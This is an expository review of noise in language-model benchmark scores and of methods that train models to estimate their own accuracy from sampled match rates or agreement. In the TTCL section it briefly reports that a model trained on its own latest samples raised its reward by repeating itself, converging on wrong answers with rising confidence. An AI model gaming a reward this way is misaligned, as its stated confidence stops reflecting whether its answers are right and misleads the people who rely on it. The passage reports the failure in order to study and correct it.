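
Pairing or averaging alone gives a modest improvement, and the two together give a large one. Wang found that a model with average accuracy μ typically has per-question success probabilities p that are close to a beta distribution with parameters μ and 1 − μ. Under that distribution, exactly half the variance of a single score comes from the question and half from sampling. Pairing removes most of the question half and averaging removes the sampling half, so using only one leaves the other half. The fit is approximate, and in Wang's data stronger models had more questions with p near 0 or 1.

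On MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. Averaging away all the sampling noise would therefore cut the total standard error by more than half.

The clearest gain came from comparing two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per question, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging the answers from five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions) of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Wang estimates that question noise here was only about a sixth of sampling noise, measured as standard errors. Averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the standard error to about 24% of its single-answer size, and further sampling could not reduce it below about 17%.

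To measure sampling noise, an evaluator should keep the result for every question rather than take the standard deviation of a few overall scores, as many reports do. In Wang's example of 100 questions with p = 0.5 and five runs, the noise estimate from the five overall scores has about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. Estimates of question noise from a few answers per question also need a bias correction, because match rates differ between questions by chance even when p does not. With five answers per question on MATH500, leaving out this correction gave errors of about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce them.

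With enough samples, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, one model has p = 0.60 on every one of 100 true/false questions and another has p = 0.61. Enough samples will establish that the second is better, but with majority voting both would get every question right.

### When only more questions help

Suppose two models each give the same answer every time they are asked a given question. One gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and the other gets 52. If their correct answers are uncorrelated across questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about seven points. Repeating the questions adds no information, so only new questions can reduce that error.

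Zhou and colleagues found real models close to this extreme. At a temperature of 0.3, a model on average passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the 99 programming problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for accuracy on new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the most variable answers. Increasing the number of problems by about a third, with one answer to each, would also narrow the median model's interval by 14%.

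In this study, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard remained too close to separate even with paired resampling of the problems. Five runs had already removed most of the sampling noise, and the remaining uncertainty came mostly from differences in which of the 99 problems each model could solve.

Temperature explains some of the contrast with Wang's results. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do, Wang found that question noise was larger than sampling noise at temperature 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. A pilot with two or three answers per question is enough to show which is larger. More samples per question are usually worthwhile for scoring a model on these particular questions, or for comparing similar models at a normal temperature. For estimating a single model's accuracy on new questions, adding questions is usually better.

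*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that noise from questions, prompt wordings and repeated answers shrinks as an evaluator collects more of each. But the uncertainty from the choice of temperature and scoring method shrinks only if the evaluator tries others.

### Correlations in practice

The largest direct test of independence is a study by Fortuna and Bertalanič of 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. Each model answered each question about 350 times. A model's errors were nearly uncorrelated given the question but correlated at 0.906 across questions. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated that the reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been equally scattered but centred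 on the truth.

Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million for the median model, but this pattern accounts for only about 17% of the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question. Raising the temperature changed the error of teams made up of copies of one model by at most about 1%. Letting the copies debate for three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but did not change the shared error. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than those models' own teams, because errors from different models correlated at only 0.591. However, no mixture beat the most accurate single model.

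The shared error can be just as strong on yes/no questions. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave models profiles of real American survey respondents, with details such as age, education and ideology, and asked whom each had voted for in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. There were between 1,978 and 5,141 respondents per election. At temperature 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the same candidate in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of respondents, but was right only 82% to 85% of the time. These figures imply a correlation of at least 0.98 between the scores of two answers about the same respondent. Llama-3.1-8B gave unanimous answers for 84% to 90% of respondents.

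Taking the most common answer from five runs therefore changed very little. Claude's answers exaggerated the gap between men's and women's votes about threefold, and using five runs instead of one did not detectably reduce the errors for racial and ethnic groups. Unanimous answers are also a problem if an evaluator wants to read answer frequencies as probabilities. People with identical profiles can vote differently, so a well-calibrated model's answers should often vary between runs. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude only a voter's gender, race or education, it named the same candidate in all 20 repetitions for every group.

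Varying the prompt to reduce repeated errors showed no clear benefit in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), which tested the idea on the 50 problems of AIMO 3, a contest in olympiad mathematics for AI systems. The system took a weighted vote over up to eight answers from gpt-oss-120b. With the same prompt for every answer, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures of prompts, with instructions such as starting from small cases or working backwards, scored 40, 40 and 38.

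Those scores show no improvement, but each mixture had only one run, so a real gain or loss of a point or two would have been undetectable. The paper's claim that more diversity makes performance worse goes beyond this evidence. A single run can be misleading, as with another prompt that told the model to write code first, which scored 41 on the first run, then 38 and 34.

Nitarach explains the failure by saying that the answers were already uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, at temperature 1, but the calculation behind this claim can't support it. For each problem with v correct answers out of N, the formula takes the fraction of pairs in which both are correct, subtracts (v/N)², and divides by (v/N)(1 − v/N). The result is always −1/(N − 1), whatever the value of v. It is −0.143 for any problem with eight answers, so the reported correlations depend only on how many answers each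 problem had.

The AIMO 3 experiments also show that taking more samples can change p. All the answers had to be finished within five hours. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved an average of 31 problems with eight answers per problem but 26 in a run with 32 answers per problem, because each attempt had less time. Its accuracy on single attempts fell from 61% to 52%.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that results often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Using data from AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents, they fit a model that predicts success from each system's ability and each task's difficulty. The fit improves markedly when they allow extra variation. This variation could come from conditions shared within a run, or from a system being better at some tasks than its overall ability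 suggests. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results varied between runs even at temperature 0.

A chat product's memory feature can make repeated answers depend on one another, even in supposedly separate sessions. In a small exploratory investigation posted on a web forum in 2026, an engineer asked four chat models for the total playing time in one season of each of eight sports leagues. Each model answered each question five times in each of two rounds, for 320 answers in all. The engineer had first tried this with memory on, found that answers became artificially consistent across sessions, and switched it off for the investigation itself. The post doesn't measure the size of this effect, and the engineer describes the work as a source of hypotheses.

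### What the match rate can't reveal

Even 10,000 samples can't show whether the reference answer is right. Llama-3-70B-Instruct matched the reference at least once on every GSM8K problem Brown and colleagues tested except one, which it never matched in 10,000 attempts. In that problem, a man loses $5 on a horse race, wins $1 more than twice that amount on the next, then loses 1.5 times his winnings. He wins $11 and then loses $16.50, so his average loss over the three races is $3.50. The answer key says $3 because whoever wrote it multiplied 1.5 by 10 instead of 11.

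The weaker 8B model matched this wrong key at least three times, so its mistakes gave it a higher match rate than the 70B model. Anyone looking only at the match rates would conclude that the problem was too hard for the 70B model. Wrong keys are especially harmful when extrapolating pass@k, because a question with a wrong key looks exactly like one with a very small p, and questions with very small p determine the prediction.

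Automatic tests have similar faults. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the data set itself lists as correct. On 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one of these solutions failed. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 issues had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another, and for 30 of them this happened even with the reference solution. Brown and colleagues ran those tests 11 times and took the majority verdict, which makes the results more consistent but does not correct a test that is consistently wrong.

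In the Fermi study, all 15 models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. This agreement doesn't identify the cause, which could be similar training data, something about the questions or mistakes in the answer key. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possible errors, but removing those questions changed the models' average error by only 5.3%, so most of the shared error probably comes from the models rather than the key.

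## Experiments that train models on their own success rates

Computing a match rate takes many sampled answers and a reference answer, so match rates are of little direct use to someone who asks a new question once. Several research groups have used them as training data so that a model can estimate p on new questions without repeated sampling.

### Predicting success before answering

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They define the true P(IK) as the match rate, the fraction of answers sampled at temperature 1 that are correct. The prediction comes from a *value head*, an extra output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the question into a number between 0 and 1. The model produces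 this number before it answers, so the number applies to the question rather than to any particular answer.

The predictions were good on questions like those used in training. A model trained only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also partly predicted which arithmetic, programming and story-completion problems it would solve, but its confidence on these tasks was poorly calibrated. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a document relevant to the question or a useful hint for a mathematics problem, even though the training prompts contained only questions.

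A model could learn to predict its own success by learning which questions are hard for any model, without learning anything about itself. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was only somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so general difficulty probably accounts for much of what they learned.

Some later methods still predict success before the model answers, while others train the model to state its confidence in an answer it has just given. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) takes the second approach. It gives each answer a reward of z − (c − z)², where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and c is the stated confidence. If the model can't tell its correct answers to a question from its wrong ones, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, the model's accuracy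 on that question. A single graded answer can therefore replace a match rate as the training signal.

### Ten graded answers for each set of evidence

Li and colleagues extended this training to cases where the model has only part of the relevant information. A doctor choosing between a diagnosis and another test needs to know how likely a correct diagnosis is with the current results. Their method, SuffiCE, works as follows:

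1. Pair each question with several subsets of the available evidence, such as the patient's history alone or the history and an X-ray. Each pair is an *evidence state*.
2. Sample K = 10 answers to each state at temperature 1 from a model whose weights stay fixed.
3. Grade the answers against the reference and record the match rate.
4. Ask a copy of the model to choose between A (answer now) and S (seek more information). Its confidence is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and S.
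5. Train a small set of additional weights on the copy so that this confidence predicts the match rate.

At deployment, the copy reads the question and evidence once, without sampling any answers.

Li and colleagues used three data sets. MIMIC contains 200 emergency admissions, and for each one the model must choose among four abdominal diseases. MedQA contains 209 cases based on medical licensing questions, and the model names a diagnosis in its own words. The 280 MuSiQue questions each require facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers compared SuffiCE with the copy's confidence before training, a probability the model states in words, and *Platt scaling*. Platt scaling, the strongest of these three baselines, fits two parameters that rescale the untrained confidence to the match rates without changing the order of the states.

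| Model | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.143 / 0.097 / 0.085 | 0.132 / 0.108 / 0.103 | 0.122 / 0.097 / 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.124 / 0.110 / 0.098 | 0.268 / 0.134 / 0.107 | 0.197 / 0.099 / 0.078 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.127 / 0.099 / 0.080 | 0.143 / 0.126 / 0.091 | 0.182 / 0.123 / 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.219 / 0.124 / 0.105 | 0.223 / 0.150 / 0.141 | 0.184 / 0.142 / 0.134 |

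Each cell gives the Brier score before training, after Platt scaling and after SuffiCE. SuffiCE had the lowest score in all 12 cases, but Platt scaling alone achieved about three quarters of the average improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the overall level of confidence, which takes only two parameters once the match rates are available.

These scores are lower than ordinary Brier scores would be, because they compare confidence with the match rate over ten answers instead of a single 0-or-1 outcome. For a given state, if c is the confidence and p is the probability that an answer matches, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p)/10, while the second term of an ordinary Brier score is p(1 − p). Based on the sampling noise that Li and colleagues report, SuffiCE's ordinary scores, averaged over the four models, would be about 0.12 on MIMIC, 0.18 on MedQA and 0.16 on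 MuSiQue, compared with 0.09, 0.11 and 0.10 on their measure.

SuffiCE makes a model's confidence respond better to the evidence than Platt scaling does. A model that reports 0.5 both with and without a key test result may be calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide whether to order the test. On MuSiQue questions where each fact leads to the next, a model given the first two of the three paragraphs had an average confidence of 0.71 before training, but answered only 6% of the questions correctly. After training, its average confidence was 0.16.

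Each test set contains only 60 to 80 problems. The three training runs behind each SuffiCE score differ only in batch order and starting weights, so the reported spread between runs does not include the uncertainty from the choice of problems. A language model also graded all the MedQA answers and many of the MuSiQue ones. If that grader makes consistent mistakes, an estimator that learns to predict them gets a better score, because the test uses the same grader.

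The overall level of confidence did not transfer between the two medical data sets. Qwen3.5-9B is right about 81% of the time on MIMIC and 50% on MedQA. After training on MedQA, the model was underconfident on MIMIC, and its Brier score of 0.167 was worse than the untrained model's 0.124. The trained model still ranked the states better than the untrained one did. Four years earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found useful discrimination but poor calibration on new tasks.

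### Why noisy targets give the right optimum

A match rate from ten answers is a rough target. At p = 0.5, its standard error is 0.16. SuffiCE can still learn the right value because of its loss function, binary *cross-entropy*. For a confidence c and a match rate p̂, the loss is

L = −p̂ ln c − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − c)

This expression is linear in p̂. Averaging it over all the answers the model might have given therefore replaces p̂ with its expected value, p:

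E[L] = −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to c is −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = p. The expected loss doesn't depend on K, the number of answers per state, so the optimum is the same for any K. For example, if p = 0.75 and K = 1, the target is 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, and a confidence of 0.75 gives the lowest expected loss.

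Squared error has the same property, but some other losses, such as absolute error, don't. With K = 1 and p = 0.75, the expected absolute error for a confidence c is 0.75(1 − c) + 0.25c. This is smallest at c = 1, so training on it would push the confidence to certainty.

Li and colleagues also prove that the average squared distance between c and p is at most half the amount by which the expected loss exceeds its minimum. For example, if the expected loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the root-mean-square error in confidence is at most 0.1.

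These results concern the expected loss. In practice, each state in the training set has one fixed match rate, and a large enough model can memorise that rate, error included. The errors cancel out only to the extent that the model has to use the same features to predict many different states. Discarding states because of their own match rates can also undo the guarantee, because it biases the remaining targets.

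### Training without failures

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), filtering the training questions removed most of the information in the targets. The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that initially reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of its answers. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and converted the number correct into a confidence between 5% and 95%. The paper calls this signal self-consistency, but it counts matches with the reference answer, not agreement among the samples. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the confidence.

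Cacioli had registered the plan before collecting the evaluation data. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions on which the most common answer was correct. That left 1,107 questions, and on 963 of them all ten sampled answers were correct. At least 87% of the training examples therefore had the same target, 95%, and the model could do well by giving that number every time.

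On 1,000 new questions, the trained model did slightly worse than the original. Cacioli measured *AUROC*, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered decision rules, the study should have stopped there.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including 729 that the model had got wrong all ten times. AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 in a control run with the same answers but randomly shuffled confidences, so the improvement depended on the match rates and not just on practice with the output format. The result needs replication because Cacioli made this change after seeing the failure and tested one model with one random seed.

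Accuracy fell to 49.7% without the filter, almost exactly as far as with it, so the filter did not visibly reduce the loss.

The trained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers given 95% confidence were correct 77.1% of the time, and those given 5% were correct 22.3%, which implies a Brier score of about 0.21. Reporting 77% and 22% instead would lower the score to about 0.175. Cacioli attributes the two-valued output to the training data, in which 85% of the questions had either zero or ten correct answers.

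The way the model reports its confidence probably contributes too. When the targets are pieces of text, cross-entropy trains the model to assign each possible number the right probability, but Cacioli's evaluation always used the most likely token. If three quarters of a set of similar questions have a target of 95% and the rest have a target of 5%, the model will output 95% for all of them. SuffiCE avoids this by using the probability itself as the confidence.

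The shuffled control also shows that memorisation is a practical concern. Its training loss ended about as low as in the run with real match rates, even though random targets contain no pattern to learn, so a low training loss is not evidence that a model has learned to predict its success.

### Agreement as the target

All the match rates above require graded answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) trains on agreement instead, using as few as two responses per question. Its method, BASC, samples two responses and records 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. For a given first answer, this result is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the model gives that answer again. A single comparison gives little information about one question, but the argument for noisy targets applies here too, so hundreds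 of comparisons can train a useful predictor.

In the main version of BASC, a logistic regression on the model's internal state predicts whether a second answer would match the first. *Isotonic regression* on a separate set of questions then corrects the level of these predictions. It sorts the responses by predicted score and pools neighbouring ones wherever the match frequency would otherwise fall as the score rises. Each group's confidence is the fraction of its second answers that matched. At deployment, the model generates one response, and the fitted functions convert its internal state into a confidence.

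Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on two mathematics data sets and six of those models on three question-answering sets, for 36 combinations. For each combination, they used 400 questions for training and 600 for testing. The table gives the average calibration error for each kind of task and the Brier score over all 36 combinations.

| Source of confidence | References for training? | Error, mathematics | Error, question answering | Brier score |
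|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | no | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.222 |
| Confidence stated in words | no | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.281 |
| BASC, two responses per question | no | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.162 |
| Same method, graded answers | yes | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Agreement with 100 samples at test time | no | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.125 |

The rows for BASC and graded answers are an unusually direct comparison of agreement and correctness as training targets. Using agreement does almost no harm on mathematics but nearly doubles the calibration error on question answering, presumably because the models repeat wrong answers more often there. Drawing a hundred samples at test time gives the best Brier score and an AUROC of 0.836, against 0.685 for BASC, so estimating from one response instead loses much of the information about individual questions.

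BASC trained on 800 responses was better calibrated than models trained on 8,000 responses to predict each question's agreement rate directly. But BASC had a separate correction step and the other models did not, so this comparison overstates the advantage of two-response targets. Without that step, BASC's calibration error was about twice as large. When both approaches had the correction, BASC still ranked answers better with ten or fewer responses per question.

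Zollo and colleagues prove that the confidence becomes calibrated to agreement as the number of correction questions grows, whatever the distribution of the data. The guarantee is weak for practical numbers of questions because its bound shrinks roughly with the sixth root of that number, so halving the bound takes at least 64 times as many questions. As with TTCL's bound, calibration to correctness also depends on a quantity that can't be measured without reference answers. Here, that quantity is the average difference between correctness and agreement among answers with the same confidence.

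### Training the model that answers

Unlike BASC, which leaves the answering model unchanged, TTCL trains the model on the test questions, without using reference answers, to improve both its answers and its stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues sample 32 responses per question, each containing reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence. A response earns one reward if its answer matches the majority answer, and this reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens. A second reward, which affects only the confidence tokens, is the negative squared difference between the stated confidence and the answer's frequency among the 32 responses.

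If both rewards used the latest samples, the model could increase its reward by repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 problems. They show four questions on which the samples converged on a wrong answer while the stated confidence rose towards 1. TTCL therefore takes its targets from a cache of answer frequencies, which it fills before training. After each pass through the questions, it updates the cached distribution to a mix of 99% the old cache and 1% the latest samples.

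With the cache, calibration error fell in all 24 combinations of three models and eight benchmarks, and accuracy rose in nearly all of them. Qwen3-4B went from 59.4% to 77.8% on AMC, a set of 40 contest problems, while its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.091. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 28.3% and calibration error fell from 0.739 to 0.065. Some very low starting values inflate the average relative gain in accuracy, which was 40%. For example, Qwen3-4B's rise from 1.4% to 2.4% on SimpleQA counts as a 71% gain.

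The trained models' confidence also separated correct answers from wrong ones better. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.86. The model trained on these same questions, so the results don't show how well its confidence would work on new ones.

An ablation tested whether the confidence target needs to be a frequency. In the alternative, the majority answer had a target of 1 and every other answer a target of 0. On the round-table question from the first section, this would give the answer 24 a target of 1, although only three of eight samples gave it. The frequency target produced a lower calibration error in all eight comparisons:

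| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: majority / frequency | Qwen3-8B: majority / frequency |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 0.158 / 0.091 | 0.249 / 0.168 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.595 / 0.065 | 0.450 / 0.120 |
| Natural Questions | 0.836 / 0.155 | 0.751 / 0.190 |
| HotpotQA | 0.853 / 0.244 | 0.847 / 0.330 |

Accuracy was higher with frequency targets in four of the comparisons and lower in the other four, so the benefit is to calibration. That benefit is largest where the models are least accurate, because the majority answer there is often wrong and a target of 1 is far too high.

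Frequency targets still left large calibration errors on factual questions, with errors above 0.3 in four of the 12 combinations of model and factual benchmark. After training, Qwen3-8B had an average confidence of 0.39 on SimpleQA but was right only 3.5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was underconfident on TriviaQA, with an average confidence of 0.17 and an accuracy of 50%. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, the paper reports an error of 0.367 in its main results and 0.244 in its ablation, so small differences between its figures are weak evidence.

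Training with reference answers gives better calibration than TTCL when the answers cover the test questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained models by RLCR on the test questions and their reference answers. For Qwen3-4B, this gave an average calibration error of 0.028 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.112 for TTCL. TTCL can do better when the reference answers come from a different kind of task. Qwen3-8B trained by RLCR on other mathematics problems had an error of 0.730 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Applying TTCL to those questions reduced the error to 0.290.

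### When the targets go out of date

A confidence estimator trained on match rates can become inaccurate when the model or the protocol changes. On the MedQA test states, the average match rate is 0.50 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.71 for Kimi K2.6. If an estimator perfectly calibrated for Qwen3.5-9B were used with Kimi K2.6, its estimates would be too low by 0.21 on average. SuffiCE's targets also come from models with reasoning switched off, so they may not hold with reasoning on.

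A separate estimator can be retrained for a new answering model without changing that model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict Kimi's match rates without showing it Kimi's answers. Its Brier scores were at least as good as Kimi's when Kimi was trained to predict its own match rates, though a 4B estimator did much worse. This suggests that predicting a model's success well doesn't require privileged access to that model.

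In Cacioli's study, the same weights produce the answers and the confidence, so the training changed both. The confidence targets describe the original Gemma, which was right 57.2% of the time, but the trained model is right 49.7% of the time. Better discrimination could mean that the model predicts its success better, or that its new answers are easier to classify as right or wrong. Cacioli suggests separating these explanations by training the model to repeat its original answer word for word and add only a confidence.

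TTCL's targets are out of date by design. It trains for ten passes on the larger benchmarks, and in the last pass 91% of the cached distribution still comes from the original model. On the small contest sets, which get 40 passes, the share in the last pass is 68%. Suppose training succeeds immediately and the model always gives its original majority answer. On the remainder question, it always answers 8 and p rises from 0.75 to 1, but the cached target in the tenth pass is only 0.77. On the brick question, it always gives the wrong answer, 1.5, and p falls from 0.25 to 0, but the target is 0.66.

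Neither target is a good estimate of the trained model's p. Up-to-date frequencies would be worse on the brick question, because both targets would be 1. The old frequencies at least preserve the original model's uncertainty.

When reference answers are available, training doesn't have to rely on old samples. RLCR grades answers that the model generates during training, so its targets change along with the model. A method that trains on stored match rates could do the equivalent by sampling and grading new answers from the trained model. At ten answers for each of Cacioli's 2,000 training questions, that would require another 20,000 answers.

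## Experiments on when agreement misleads

TTCL and BASC both train on agreement instead of correctness, so they depend on how closely agreement tracks correctness. Researchers can measure this by sampling a model repeatedly on questions with known answers. In most of these experiments, accuracy rises with agreement, but the accuracy at a given level of agreement varies widely.

### Accuracy against answer frequency

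Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. They asked OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1. For each model, they took the most common answer to every question, sorted these answers by frequency into 30 groups of equal size and plotted each group's accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the two were roughly equal, so an answer it gave 60 times in 100 had about a 60% chance of being correct.

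Part of this close match may come from how the researchers counted answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) explains that they grouped answers by simple string matching, which can treat "12 May 1990" and "May 12, 1990" as different answers. Splitting equivalent answers this way lowers the measured frequencies and makes an overconfident model look better calibrated. The choice of questions has the opposite effect. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, which removed many questions that models answer consistently and correctly.

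The Sem-ECE tests by Wang, Xiao and colleagues provide a similar measurement for newer models, with answers grouped by meaning. Besides SimpleQA, they used Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, and PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things. Each cell gives a model's accuracy, followed by the calibration error of its agreement:

| Model | SimpleQA | HLE | PopQA |
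|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% / 0.20 | 10% / 0.47 | 40% / 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% / 0.35 | 21% / 0.46 | 51% / 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% / 0.18 | 15% / 0.54 | 51% / 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% / 0.36 | 7% / 0.60 | 41% / 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 26% / 0.52 | 5% / 0.69 | 39% / 0.48 |

Even the smallest error is 0.18, and the errors are largest on HLE, where the models are least accurate. In 11 of the 15 combinations, agreement was still better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words. Both the models and the grouping differ from OpenAI's test, so the results don't show that calibration has become worse since 2024.

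### High agreement on wrong answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, pooled 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science class had collected. Each member drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, on questions from GPQA-Diamond or AIME. Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was correct. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Ignoring ties, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.87.

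GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation, on GPQA-Diamond, although it was the most consistent model. Its agreement averaged 0.89 and was at least 0.8 on 77% of questions, but 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had an average agreement of 0.82 on the same questions and was slightly more accurate (52% versus 48%). In a paired comparison, prompting mini to reason step by step reduced the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong, from 39% to 28%.

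Because the class members may have shared code and did not record the exact model versions, Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini, 0.89 against 0.82, and this time their accuracy was identical. The main remaining weakness is that all the models come from one family released in 2025. In a smaller check on three Claude models, overconfidence was also greatest in the strongest one.

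*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that agreement on a wrong answer may come from a stable preference for that answer or from dependence between samples that this preference doesn't explain. Ding's data suggest that stable preferences cause many of the errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every class member who tested it, even though they wrote their own prompts. Some of these preferences are for an option's position rather than its content. According to Althoubi, the accuracy of Ding's majority answers fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled.

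Althoubi also describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question and separated out the errors where every sample gave the same wrong answer. They tried to detect errors with semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples vary in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for perfectly consistent ones. The second result follows almost by definition, because entropy is at its minimum when all the samples agree, so a consistent error can't have higher entropy than a correct answer.

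### Redrawing the same chart

Another way to test agreement is to vary how the question is presented. With photographs, this leaves some doubt about the results, because blurring an image might remove the detail needed to answer the question, which would make disagreement reasonable. Khanbayov and Kurban avoided this problem by using charts. One program draws each chart from a table of data, and another calculates the exact answer from the same table. Changing the colours, fonts, gridlines or plotting software doesn't change the data, so every version of the chart has the same known answer.

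The experiment used three generated sets of 350 questions, each with 50 questions for each of seven chart types. Some questions ask for a value or the direction of a trend, and others require a comparison or some arithmetic. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. Three open models each answered every question eight times, with the chart drawn differently each time. The temperature was 0, so only the drawing changed from one answer to the next.

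| Model | Accuracy, one chart | Accuracy, eight combined | AUROC of agreement | AUROC where at least five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 70.1% | 0.864 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 62.6% | 0.858 | 0.74 |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 62.4% | 0.907 | 0.77 |

For the combined answer, the researchers took the most common response, or the median if the answers were numbers.

The AUROCs in the fourth column partly result from how Khanbayov and Kurban defined correctness for this measure. They counted a question as correct if the model was right on more than half of its eight charts. This is nearly impossible when no answer appears more than four times, so low agreement almost guarantees that the question counts as incorrect. The last column, calculated from the paper's grouped results, excludes those questions. Agreement still separates right from wrong among the remaining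 questions, but less well.

When all eight answers agreed, the three models were right on 91%, 86% and 92% of questions. When five of the eight agreed, they were right on 47%, 38% and 44%. Unanimous answers were usually right, but about one in ten was wrong.

Redrawing the chart helped more than sampling repeatedly from one drawing. Eight samples of a single chart at temperature 0.7 changed the accuracy of the combined answer by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, while redrawing raised it by about six. The AUROC of agreement was also 0.06 to 0.16 higher with redrawing, but this comparison is biased in favour of redrawing because the test of correctness uses the same eight answers.

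The choice of plotting library affected agreement most. Two answers differed 46% of the time when different libraries had drawn the charts, and 36% of the time when the same library had drawn both. In an earlier version of the experiment, a space in a folder name stopped one of the two libraries from working, so the generator drew every chart with the other. Agreement then predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the model's tokens did, for all three models. Once both libraries worked, agreement was the better predictor for two models and tied for the third.

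### Fine-tuning on consensus

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested training a model on its own majority answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 250 questions about five chart types, using the majority answer over eight drawings as the label. They held out 100 questions about pie charts and logarithmic axes for testing. Three of the five runs used one generated set with different random seeds, and the other two used the remaining sets.

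The accuracy of the combined answer fell in all five runs, by 3.6 to 21.2 percentage points on the chart types used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on the two held-out types. Accuracy on single charts fell by 8.4 to 18.8 points on the held-out types. On the training types, it fell in three runs and rose by about a point or less in the other two. Agreement on the held-out types rose in every run, even though accuracy fell.

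Khanbayov and Kurban's explanation is that this training strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. This was likely to do harm on scatter plots, because the original model was right on only 20% to 32% of them. After training, its accuracy on them stayed about the same on one generated set and fell to between 0% and 6% on the other two.

This explanation is incomplete. If training only strengthened existing preferences, the combined answer would stay the same, so its accuracy would not fall. The explanation also doesn't account for the losses on chart types that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning on 250 questions may have damaged the model more generally. Training another copy on the correct answers to the same questions would help separate the two effects.

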